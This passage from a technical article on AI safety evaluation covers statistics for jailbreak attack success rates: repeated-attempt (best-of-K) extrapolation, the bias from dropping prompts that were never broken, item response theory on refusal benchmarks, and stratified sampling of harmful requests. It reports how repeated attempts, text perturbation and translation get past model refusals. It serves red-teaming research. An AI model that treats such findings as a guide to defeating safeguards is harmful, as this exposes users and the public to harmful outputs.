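| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 50 |
| Informal manual review | About 42 |

The same requests can have a measured success rate of 0% with one attempt each and 50% with 100 attempts each. If every attempt independently had about a 0.7% chance of success, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 attempts would be 50%, but a test that tried 50 requests once each would have a 71% chance of producing no successes.

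The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that independently misjudges 1% of safe answers as harmful would count 39.5% of prompts as broken after 50 attempts and 63% after 100, even if every answer were safe. False alarms could in principle account for the whole 50% under the stricter judge. The manual review suggests they don't, since its results largely matched that judge's, but the reviewer had no formal criteria. The 100% under keyword matching is much less believable, because some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent.

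Other models gain far less from repetition. In the tests from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, GPT-4o's rate on plain requests rose only from 7% with five attempts to 11% with 80. If all the requests had been equally likely to succeed, the rate would have reached 69%. Most of them must have had almost no chance of success, which makes that set more like set B.

### Predicting the rate after thousands of attempts

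Testing every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the best-of-K rate from fewer attempts. The chance that a single prompt remains unbroken shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, so it declines exponentially. Yet in several experiments, the share of unbroken prompts in a set fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, K⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.5, for example, making 100 times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to a tenth of its earlier value.

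Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the hardest prompts explain this pattern. Easy prompts succeed early, while those with a very small p take far more attempts. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b for large K if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). In their jailbreak data, which covered 159 HarmBench prompts, every prompt eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B. That model had no such concentration of prompts with p near zero, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

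The exponent therefore depends partly on how many nearly unbreakable prompts a set contains. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear in benchmarks partly because their makers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to interesting patterns.

A practical method of prediction comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit it to the number of successes on each prompt in n attempts. A smaller α means more prompts near zero. For large K, the unbroken share is proportional to K⁻ᵅ, so

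predicted best-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − best-of-n rate) × (n / K)ᵅ

If attacks succeed on 80% of prompts within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 92%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench prompts, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

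*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed power law. It models the logarithm of p as roughly normally distributed, which leaves fewer prompts with p extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. In this model, the exponent keeps rising with K. Biroli tested this with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench prompts, using two Qwen2.5 models and an attack that adds random noise to the model's input. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. When extrapolating from 100 attempts, Biroli's method typically mispredicted the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method on the two models.

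This is good evidence against a constant exponent for these models and this attack, and Biroli got similar results with a second judge. The success rates themselves are less meaningful, because in a blind human check of one model's answers, only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the second judge had flagged.

### What happens when the hardest prompts are missing

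Prompts that never succeed during a test strongly affect these predictions, and one easy mistake is to treat them as unbreakable. A simple method estimates p for each prompt as its share of successes and puts that into the formula. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts then gets a p of zero, so the method predicts it will never succeed. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were 12 points off on average and never too high.

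Dropping such prompts causes the opposite error. Suppose 50 prompts in a set of 100 succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt, 30 with probability 0.01 and 20 with probability 0.001. A tester tries each one 100 times and deletes those that never succeed, perhaps assuming they are faulty. On average, about 71 prompts remain, including only about two of the hardest 20. The table shows the expected success rates on new attempts.

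| Attempts per prompt | All prompts (%) | Never-broken prompts deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 70.9 | 87.8 |
| 1,000 | 92.6 | 99.0 |

The one-attempt rate rises by only 2 points, but the share of prompts still unbroken after 1,000 attempts falls from 7.4% to 1.0%. A tester who reused the original 100 attempts would report a best-of-100 rate of 100%, because every remaining prompt succeeded at least once in those attempts. Test sets built from past successful jailbreaks have a similar effect, because they leave out requests for which no jailbreak worked.

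Biroli's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of prompts can matter on real data. One analysis fitted each prompt separately and had to leave out 20 of the 100 prompts, including those with fewer than three successes. Another used all 100 and treated a prompt without successes as having a low but unknown success probability p. Biroli measures a prompt's difficulty by its barrier, −ln p, which averaged 2.05 in the first analysis and 2.75 in the second. These averages correspond to typical success probabilities of 13% and 6%.

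If barriers are normally distributed with the spreads that Biroli reports, about 0.06% of prompts would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts under the first analysis, and about 1.5% under the second. The model looks much less resistant when the hardest prompts are missing. The two analyses also handle random error differently, but they gave nearly the same average barrier (3.08 and 3.07) on a Qwen model for which neither left out any prompts. This suggests that the missing prompts caused most of the difference on Llama.

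Even an unfiltered prompt set is finite, so it has a hardest prompt. Once the number of attempts is well above 1/p for that prompt, the unbroken share falls exponentially, however many harder requests exist outside the set. Biroli tested random subsets of AdvBench and found that this faster decline began later in larger subsets. AdvBench's near-copies probably make it begin earlier than in a set of 400 distinct requests. A best-of-K rate close to 100% therefore shows that the attack can break the prompts in the set, but shows little about harder requests.

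At moderate numbers of attempts, omitting prompts at random distorts results less than omitting them selectively. When Feng and colleagues fitted their model to 80 of the 159 prompts, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. They warn that the fitted parameters are specific to the chosen prompts and may change if the mix of prompts changes.

### Comparing attacks with repeated attempts

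A fair comparison gives each attack the same number of attempts, but which attack does better may depend on that number. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack making random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another attack, ADV-LLM, after one attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, its rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. This pattern is expected when one attack has a small chance of succeeding on many prompts and the other has a large chance on fewer. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, rather than reporting a single figure, shows where the order changes.

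Giving attacks unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse their ranking. In tests on Vicuna by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of prompts with up to 25 answers per prompt, while DeepInception, which uses a fictional story, succeeded on 32% with one answer per prompt. When both were limited to five answers per prompt, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers was not the only change.

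Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any best-of-K result with a control that repeats the plain prompts K times. The control should use the same model settings and judge as the attack, so that any difference in success rates reflects the effect of disguising the prompts rather than the extra attempts. The control can also show whether the judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, although the judge may make more mistakes on attacked prompts than on plain ones.

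Publishing the number of successes on each prompt lets readers calculate the rate for other numbers of attempts, or without certain prompts. If k of M recorded attempts on a prompt succeeded, the chance that a random K of them include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from M. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the best-of-10 figure for that prompt is 27%. The calculation is exact for the recorded attempts, but K can't exceed M.

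*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the result describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. If the model gives the same answer every time, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A simple check is to count the distinct answers to each prompt and divide by the number of attempts. In the paper's main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. Attempts that produce different answers may still not be independent. Some attacks use each refusal to improve the next attempt, so their attempts are not interchangeable and neither formula applies. To estimate p for such an attack, a tester would have to repeat the whole search from the start several times on each prompt.

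## Measuring the difficulty of each prompt with item response theory

Repeated attempts on a prompt give an estimate of p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, but only for one model and one attack. If p is low, most models may refuse the prompt, or this model may be unusually good at refusing. Testers can tell which explanation is right if many models answer the same prompts. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, uses all the results to estimate each prompt's difficulty and each model's ability. A tester can then compare models that answered different prompts.

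### The two-parameter model

Researchers who apply IRT to safety tests usually count a safe answer as a pass and a harmful answer, which adds to the ASR, as a failure. Each language model has an ability θ, which measures how good it is at giving safe answers, and each prompt has a difficulty b, which measures how hard it is to answer safely. Both are on the same scale, and the probability of a safe answer depends on the difference θ − b.

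That difference can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. IRT therefore puts it through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 or 0 as x becomes very large or very negative. In the simplest version, called the Rasch or one-parameter model, the chance of a safe answer is σ(θ − b). The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each prompt, which determines how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones:

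chance of a safe answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Suppose a model trained to refuse baking requests has θ = 1, and every prompt has a = 1.5. On a prompt with b = 0, the chance of a safe answer is σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the model fails 18% of the time. On a prompt with b = 1, the chance is σ(0) = 0.5, so it fails 50% of the time. A tester who used only the first kind of prompt would report a much lower failure rate for this model than a tester who used only the second.

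If they know the difficulties, they can work backwards. For prompts that share the same a and b,

θ = b + ln(safe answers / harmful answers) / a

With 9 failures on 50 easy prompts, the first tester gets an ability estimate of 0 + ln(41/9) / 1.5 = 1.01. With 25 failures on 50 hard prompts, the second gets 1 + ln(25/25) / 1.5 = 1. The two estimates agree, although the failure rates differ by 32 percentage points.

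Discrimination affects how well a prompt with b = 1 separates a model with θ = 0 from one with θ = 2. If a = 0.5, the models fail 62% and 38% of the time, respectively. If a = 3, they fail 95% and 5% of the time, so a single answer is much better evidence of which model gave it.

A program estimates a, b and θ by searching for the values that best fit the observed passes and failures, usually with mild assumptions about which values are plausible. The data alone can't fix the zero point of the scale, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged. By convention, the abilities of the models used for calibration have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out, a θ of 1.2 therefore means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of some group, and you can't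 tell from the number which group.

### Using anchor prompts to put different sets on one scale

Suppose a tester calibrates one prompt set on last year's models and another on this year's, which are safer. The average model gets θ = 0 both times, so the improvement doesn't show up in the scores. The tester can solve this by including some of the same prompts, called anchors, in both sets.

The anchor prompts haven't changed, so if their average difficulty is 0.2 in the first calibration and −0.6 in the second, the second scale is 0.8 too low. The tester adds 0.8 to every difficulty and ability from the second calibration, which moves this year's average model from 0 to 0.8. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties also differs between the two calibrations, the tester first rescales the second to match the first.

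Exam boards routinely link calibrations from different periods. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links four quarterly calibrations of the Duolingo English Test, after screening for unsuitable anchor items. The same method would help link the quarterly releases of new jailbreak prompts that Beyer and colleagues propose.

Anchors work only if their difficulty stays the same. If this year's models have trained on the anchors, the anchors look easier than they are. Their average might fall to −1.0 instead of −0.6, and the tester would add 1.2 instead of 0.8 and overestimate the new models' safety. The tester could spot a few leaked anchors because their difficulty would have changed more than that of the others, but comparing the anchors with one another would not reveal a leak that affected all of them equally.

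A second approach calibrates the anchors once and keeps their difficulties fixed. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, did this with 293 anchors made by combining harmful requests with jailbreak techniques. They sent each anchor 40 times to each of nine open models and fitted the Rasch model. To place a new model on the scale, they estimate only its θ. To add a new prompt, they send it to the nine original models and estimate only its b.

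Wang and colleagues checked how much the difficulties depend on the nine models by removing one model at a time. The order of the prompts hardly changed (lowest rank correlation 0.992), and half of the difficulties moved by less than 0.12. But 5% moved by more than 0.44, and across the four kinds of test in the study, the typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as random error alone would produce. The difficulties therefore depend partly on which models they chose.

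The scale is also unreliable beyond the range of those nine models, whose abilities on harmful requests ran from −0.76 to 1.05. Three of five new models were safer than any of the nine. One of the three, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 4.91 on a short test and 3.60 on all the anchors. The estimate fell to 3.28 after Wang and colleagues added 47 prompts chosen to be hard for that model. An old scale measures the safest new models poorly because few of its prompts are hard enough for them.

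### Which prompts are informative

A prompt that a model always refuses, or never refuses, reveals little about its exact ability. Fisher information expresses this as a number. In the two-parameter model, with P as the chance of a safe answer, a prompt's information about a model with ability θ is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information a prompt provides about a model's ability is highest when the model passes half the time, which happens when the prompt's difficulty, b, equals the model's ability, θ. It also grows with the square of the prompt's discrimination, a. Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how many prompts a tester needs for a standard error of 0.3 if a = 1.5 for every prompt.

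| θ − b | Failure rate (%) | Information per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 0.10 | 110 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.024 | 455 |

There are two ways to use this. A fixed short test consists of the prompts that provide the most information across the expected range of abilities, and every model gets the same ones. An adaptive test chooses prompts for each model as it goes along:

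1. The program starts with a guess, usually θ = 0.
2. It sends the prompt with the most information at the current estimate.
3. It updates the estimate from the answer. A refusal raises it, so the next prompt is usually harder, and a harmful answer lowers it.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used a set number of prompts or the standard error is small enough.

### Why the failure rate on a short test is misleading

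The most informative prompts are those a model fails about half the time, so the raw failure rate on them is a poor guide to the failure rate on the full set. Suppose a set of 100 baking prompts has 80 easy ones with b = −2 and 20 hard ones with b = 1, all with a = 1.5. The 20 hard prompts are the most informative for two models with θ = 1 and θ = 0.

| Prompts | Failure rate, θ = 1 (%) | Failure rate, θ = 0 (%) |
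|---|---|---|
| 20 hard | 50.0 | 81.8 |
| 80 easy | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| All 100 | 10.9 | 20.1 |

A tester who published the failure rates from the short test would report 50% instead of 10.9% for the first model, and a gap of 32 points between the models instead of 9. An adaptive test can instead shrink the gap. If it has enough prompts of every difficulty, it gives each model prompts that the model fails about half the time, so a safe model and an unsafe one may both finish with a failure rate near 50%.

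Filtering ordinary benchmarks has a similar effect. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) cut MMLU by 43% by removing easy, leaked and near-duplicate questions. The scores of 11 models fell by 10 to 16 points, and the best model's score fell from 84.1% to 74.3%, but the models stayed in the same order. The filtered set is therefore good for ranking these models, but their scores on it are not estimates of their scores on the full MMLU.

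The tester uses the short test only to estimate θ. The formula then gives the chance of failure on every prompt in the full set, including those left out of the short test, and the average of these chances is the predicted full-set rate. Ten failures on the 20 hard prompts give θ = 1, which predicts a rate of 10.9% on all 100. This prediction assumes that the easy prompts behave as they did with earlier models. The short test could miss a new model's unusual weakness on easy requests, which might matter more for safety than the average rate.

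Even a perfect prediction gives only the success rate on the full prompt set. If that set has too many cake requests, the estimate will be biased too, and correcting it requires weighting the prompts to match the target population.

### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

The largest study of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models, once each at temperature zero, and scored the answers with each benchmark's prescribed judge. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB test whether models refuse harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC covers health requests.

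They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete results to look for a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between the scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB belong to the first factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness. OR-Bench-Hard is at the opposite end of this factor, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a second factor, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC form a third, called contextual harm. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two sets largely measure the same thing. AdvBench measures something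 partly different, although its factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

AdvBench may stand out because of its judge rather than its prompts. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks with a judge that just matches strings of text, so models that phrase their refusals in unusual ways would do badly on both, whatever the prompts were. The name "contextual harm" also fits AdvBench poorly, since its requests are short and direct. Scoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would help show how much of the third factor comes from the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about the third factor and regard only the need for at least two factors as firmly established.

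To test short versions, they repeatedly chose prompts using 75% of the models and checked the results on the other 25%. They compared each short test with random sets of the same size and applied the same correction to both, a regression that converts short-test results into full scores. These are the results for three fixed tests of 25 prompts:

| Factor | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
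|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen prompts did better every time, but only slightly for contextual harm. Adaptive tests helped most when they were very short. With about ten adaptively chosen prompts, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18–34% lower than with ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, random ones did as well as adaptive ones or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

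The choice of which scores to average can matter more than the method of choosing prompts. An average of all eight benchmarks treats answering as good on OR-Bench-Hard but refusing as good on the other seven, so the two partly cancel out. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, the rank correlation for 25 random prompts rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of the selection methods they tried improved it by as much.

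### Six benchmarks and the cost of ranking models

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked how few prompts are enough to rank models. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated the prompts on the rest, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many prompts an adaptive test needed to first reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen prompts.

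| Benchmark | Models | All prompts | Adaptive prompts | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

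The number of prompts falls by 99.9% on AIR-Bench and by 80–95% on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP, compared with 99.8% and 80–92% for fixed subsets. But on AIR-Bench, random selection caught up at about 50 prompts, which is still a 99% reduction. Much of the reduction there thus comes from the benchmark being far larger than it needs to be for this purpose. On HarmBench, random prompts were at least as good from the start, and on SafetyBench they were clearly better in large subsets.

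The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage for adaptive tests. They measured the error in the score on 296 of the prompts, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues measured rank agreement on all 400, with fewer than half as many models. Any advantage on HarmBench is probably modest and depends on whether the tester wants to estimate scores or rank models.

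A rank correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for many errors in the order of similar models. If ten models were ranked and every neighbouring pair swapped places (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation would still be 0.94. A test with a correlation of 0.90 can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, but it doesn't establish which of two similar models is safer.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT separates models near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread comes from the scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On 1,000 equally difficult prompts with a = 1, a model with one failure and a model with three would be 1.1 units apart, although two extra failures could easily be chance. The stretching does make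 it easier to see the large difference between 43 failures and one, which is easy to miss when the results appear as 95.7% and 99.9%. But it can't make a test with hardly any failures more precise, and the information formula implies large standard errors for models near the ceiling.

### Safety is not always a single scale

A single θ per model is adequate only if one quality of the model determines its answers to all the prompts. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this for HarmBench, using published results for 81 models on 398 prompts from HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of safety tests. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted different statistical models to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden answers.

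The best item response model with a single ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. A model with separate abilities for plain requests, requests with a passage of context and requests for copyrighted text gave them 77%, and it did better in all five repetitions. Ability on plain requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on context requests, but ability on copyright requests correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues explain that reproducing a protected text depends largely on what a language model has memorised. Without the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted outcomes better than one, but by a smaller margin.

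*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for MultiJail, a set of 315 mostly harmful requests in ten languages, and describes safety as mainly one scale. The strongest pattern in the MultiJail data accounted for about seven times as much variation as the next. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio was only 3.3, barely above the paper's threshold of 3.

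The two results are compatible if the number of scales depends on what a prompt set contains. HarmBench mixes formats and includes requests for copyrighted text, which differed most from the other prompts. The results may also differ because the test-takers in the MultiJail study varied less, as its 61 configurations came from 16 base models with different sampling settings. When a set needs several scales, a single θ has the same weakness as an overall ASR, because both depend on how many prompts of each kind the set contains.

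### Too few models and too many near-copies

Exam boards calibrate questions on thousands of people, while safety researchers have at most a few hundred models. With so few models, some prompts separate them almost perfectly by luck and get extremely high discrimination estimates. Researchers then select these prompts for a short test, which is another case of the winner's curse.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their set of models into two halves. They took the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On average, the prompts retained only 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values unless the data strongly support them, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

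Information depends on the square of the discrimination a, so prompts that retain 68% of their discrimination provide at best about 46% of the expected information, and the true standard error is about 1.5 times the calculated one. Without regularisation, prompts retain only 28% of their discrimination, and the true standard error would be about 3.6 times the calculated one. Stewart and colleagues had a related problem with their 81 models. When they used a single ability, giving each prompt its own discrimination made the predictions worse than assuming that all discriminations were equal.

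Prompts that every model passes or every model fails have no usable difficulty estimate, because any sufficiently extreme value fits. Researchers normally drop them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 prompts, some for this reason and others because of missing answers. Dropping the prompts on which all models agree doesn't harm a ranking of those models, but it changes the failure rate. If every model refuses 30 of 100 prompts and one model fails 20% of the other 70, its rate on the full set is 14%. To get that rate, the tester has to count the 30 dropped prompts as passes. A later model might also fail some of them.

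IRT also assumes that answers to different prompts are independent once θ is known, which near-copies violate. Ten versions of the lemon cake request, each with b = θ and a = 1.5, seem to provide total information of 5.6 and a standard error of 0.42. If a model always treats them alike, they provide only as much information as one prompt, and the standard error is 1.33. A large group of copies can also pull θ towards ability on the copied topic. The copies then appear to have high discrimination, so an adaptive test chooses them repeatedly.

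A common check is Yen's Q3, the correlation between two prompts' results after subtracting what the fitted model predicts. Pairs of near-copies should have high values. Zhang and colleagues used Q3 in their analysis of MultiJail. The check matters more for AdvBench than for most sets because AdvBench has many near-copies. The tester can then treat each group of near-copies as a single item whose score is the number of safe answers.

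### Prompts that are harder for one family of models

A prompt shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models of equal ability from different groups have different chances of passing it. Suppose two model families both have θ = 1, but a prompt has a difficulty of 0 for one and 1 for the other. With a = 1.5, the first family fails it 18% of the time and the second 50%. A set with many such prompts would make the second family look less safe.

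Stewart and colleagues looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. They sorted the models into three bands of similar ability and, within each band, compared how often the two companies' models passed each prompt. Thirteen of the 398 prompts showed a difference larger than expected by chance. When they matched models separately on plain, context and copyright requests, only one prompt showed such a difference.

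Most of the apparent differential item functioning (DIF) could come from using one ability score for several kinds of request. But the narrower ability scores are estimated from the same prompts being checked for DIF, so matching models on them can also hide real differences between the companies. With 11 models in one group, the test would probably miss moderate differences anyway.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied the effect on rankings with much more data, though their five tests measured knowledge and reasoning instead of safety. Each test had results for at least 1,800 models. Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions that differed least between model families such as Llama and Qwen, while preserving the balance of topics and difficulty. To avoid circular results, they chose the questions using models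 from half of the owners and scored the models from the other half.

The overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs from different families whose original scores were within one point, 31–47% swapped places on four of the five tests, compared with 11–25% with random halves of the questions. The fifth test showed no extra effect, and no family gained consistently across the tests. The new order isn't necessarily the right one, because a question that is harder for one family may measure a real weakness. Still, a lead of less than one point can depend on which family the questions happen to suit.

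Leaked prompts could similarly distort a single model's results if it passed hard prompts it had trained on but failed easier ones it hadn't. IRT has person-fit statistics for detecting patterns like this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to find models that they had instructed to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench prompts. It flagged at least 80% of these cases, with a cutoff that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. They didn't train any models on the prompts, so how well the method detects leaks is unknown.

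### Does difficulty stay the same under attack?

Most of these calibrations use plain prompts, while a jailbreak tester wants to know how hard the prompts are under attack. The simplest assumption is that an attack lowers the model's ability by the same amount g on every prompt:

chance of a safe answer = σ(a(θ − b − g))

This extra term is a standard addition. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which can include other influences on a score, such as the judge's strictness. An attack could be another. With a = 1.5, θ = 1 and g = 1, the failure rate would rise from 18% to 50% on a prompt with b = 0, but only from 1.1% to 4.7% on one with b = −2. The attack would have a single strength on the ability scale, even though its effect in percentage points depends on the prompts.

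Difficulties measured with plain prompts would remain valid under attack if the assumption held, but the MLCommons results by harm category suggest that it doesn't. A constant g would shift the log-odds of an unsafe answer, ln(unsafe / safe), by about the same amount in every category with similar discriminations. The actual shift was about +2.5 for violent crimes, +0.2 for privacy and −0.2 for sexual content. The +2.5 is uncertain because it depends on three unsafe answers to plain prompts, but the shift would still be about +1.4 if the true unsafe rate on plain prompts were 4.5% instead of 1.6%.

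Errors by the judge may explain some of this. If it wrongly flags 15% of safe answers to disguised requests, every category will have a rate of at least 15% under attack, and the categories with the lowest plain rates will seem to change most. IRT can allow for this with an extra parameter that caps the chance that the judge marks an answer as safe, here at 85%. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added such a cap, it didn't improve the fit on any of their benchmarks, and on several the program failed to find the best values, as you would expect with so few models.

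The study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest published equivalent to a model with an attack term, with languages in place of attacks. Translation is itself a simple way to get past refusals, so the comparison isn't far-fetched. Their formula includes the following terms:

- an ability for each model and an English difficulty for each prompt
- a general difficulty for each language, like g
- an adjustment for each combination of model and language
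- an adjustment for each combination of prompt and language

To keep the last kind of term from absorbing the general effect of a language, they chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages as anchors and assumed these prompts' adjustments were close to zero. They also used a prior that shrinks most of the other adjustments towards zero. The data were 1.9 million answers, ten for each prompt in each language from each of the 61 configurations.

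They then predicted answers left out of the fit. Given a random safe answer and a random harmful one, the full model gave the safe one the higher probability of being safe 94% of the time. Without the adjustments for prompt and language, the figure was 89%. A general difficulty for each language was therefore useful but not enough, because some prompts became much harder in particular languages. A few of these prompts had been mistranslated, such as a request about car theft that became one about warming up a car. If attacks behave like languages, some prompts will be hard under one attack and easy under another.

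Two other approaches don't assume that g is constant. Biroli gives each prompt a baseline resistance and a separate susceptibility to the attack, and estimates the correlation between them. Wang and colleagues treat every combination of request and jailbreak techniques as a prompt with its own difficulty. This doesn't require assumptions about how attacks work, but the tester has to calibrate each combination separately, and the resulting difficulties can't be used to predict how well a new attack will work.

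A direct test would need answers from many models to the same prompts, both in plain form and under attack. The tester would fit one version of the item response model with a single term per attack and another with a term for each combination of prompt and attack, then compare how well they predict answers left out of the fit. For the 264 prompts and 11 attacks of the MLCommons test, the second version would have 2,904 of these terms, so it would need strong shrinkage like that used by Zhang and colleagues. If the simpler version predicts noticeably worse, a short test of prompts chosen for plain requests may measure attacks poorly. It would leave out the prompts that every model refuses in plain form, although an attack may succeed on some of those and fail on others.

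## Correcting for selection with methods from epidemiology and survey sampling

Item response theory can put results from different prompts on one scale, but it doesn't determine how much each prompt should count towards the attack success rate (ASR). Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have long faced the same problem when sampling people. They either plan a sample so that they know each person's chance of inclusion, or reweight an unplanned sample to resemble the population. Both approaches need information that most prompt sets lack.

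### Sampling by design

A planned sample of harmful requests would take four steps:

1. The tester defines the target population and obtains a list of the requests in it, which statisticians call a sampling frame.
2. The tester divides the list into strata, which are groups such as harm categories or languages.
3. The tester decides how many requests to take from each stratum and draws them at random.
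4. The tester records every request's inclusion probability, which is the number drawn from its stratum divided by the stratum's size.

Jerzy Neyman argued for this design in a 1934 paper that compared stratified random sampling with hand-picking typical cases. Stratifying makes the estimate somewhat more precise. In the baking example where an attack succeeds on 60% of cake requests and 20% of bread requests, a simple random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.9 points. A sample with exactly 50 of each has a standard error of 4.5 points, because the number of cake requests no longer varies by chance.

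Stratified sampling helps more when requests are rare. If weapons requests make up 1% of the population, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. A stratified sample can contain 60, and the tester can give each one less weight afterwards.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested jailbreak attacks on a stratified sample of 100 HarmBench prompts, with the seven harm categories in the same proportions as in the full set of 400. Such a sample can represent HarmBench, but it has the same mix of categories, so about a quarter of its prompts should be requests for copyrighted text.

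Outsiders cannot take the first step for claims about real misuse because they have no list to sample from. They can still use a large prompt collection as the sampling frame for a narrower claim. If MLCommons had drawn its 24 prompts per category at random from AILuminate's public half, the results would have applied to that collection. Maple and colleagues used screening and review instead, but they note that the prompts are the easiest part of the benchmark to enlarge and sample more systematically.

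### Inverse-probability weighting

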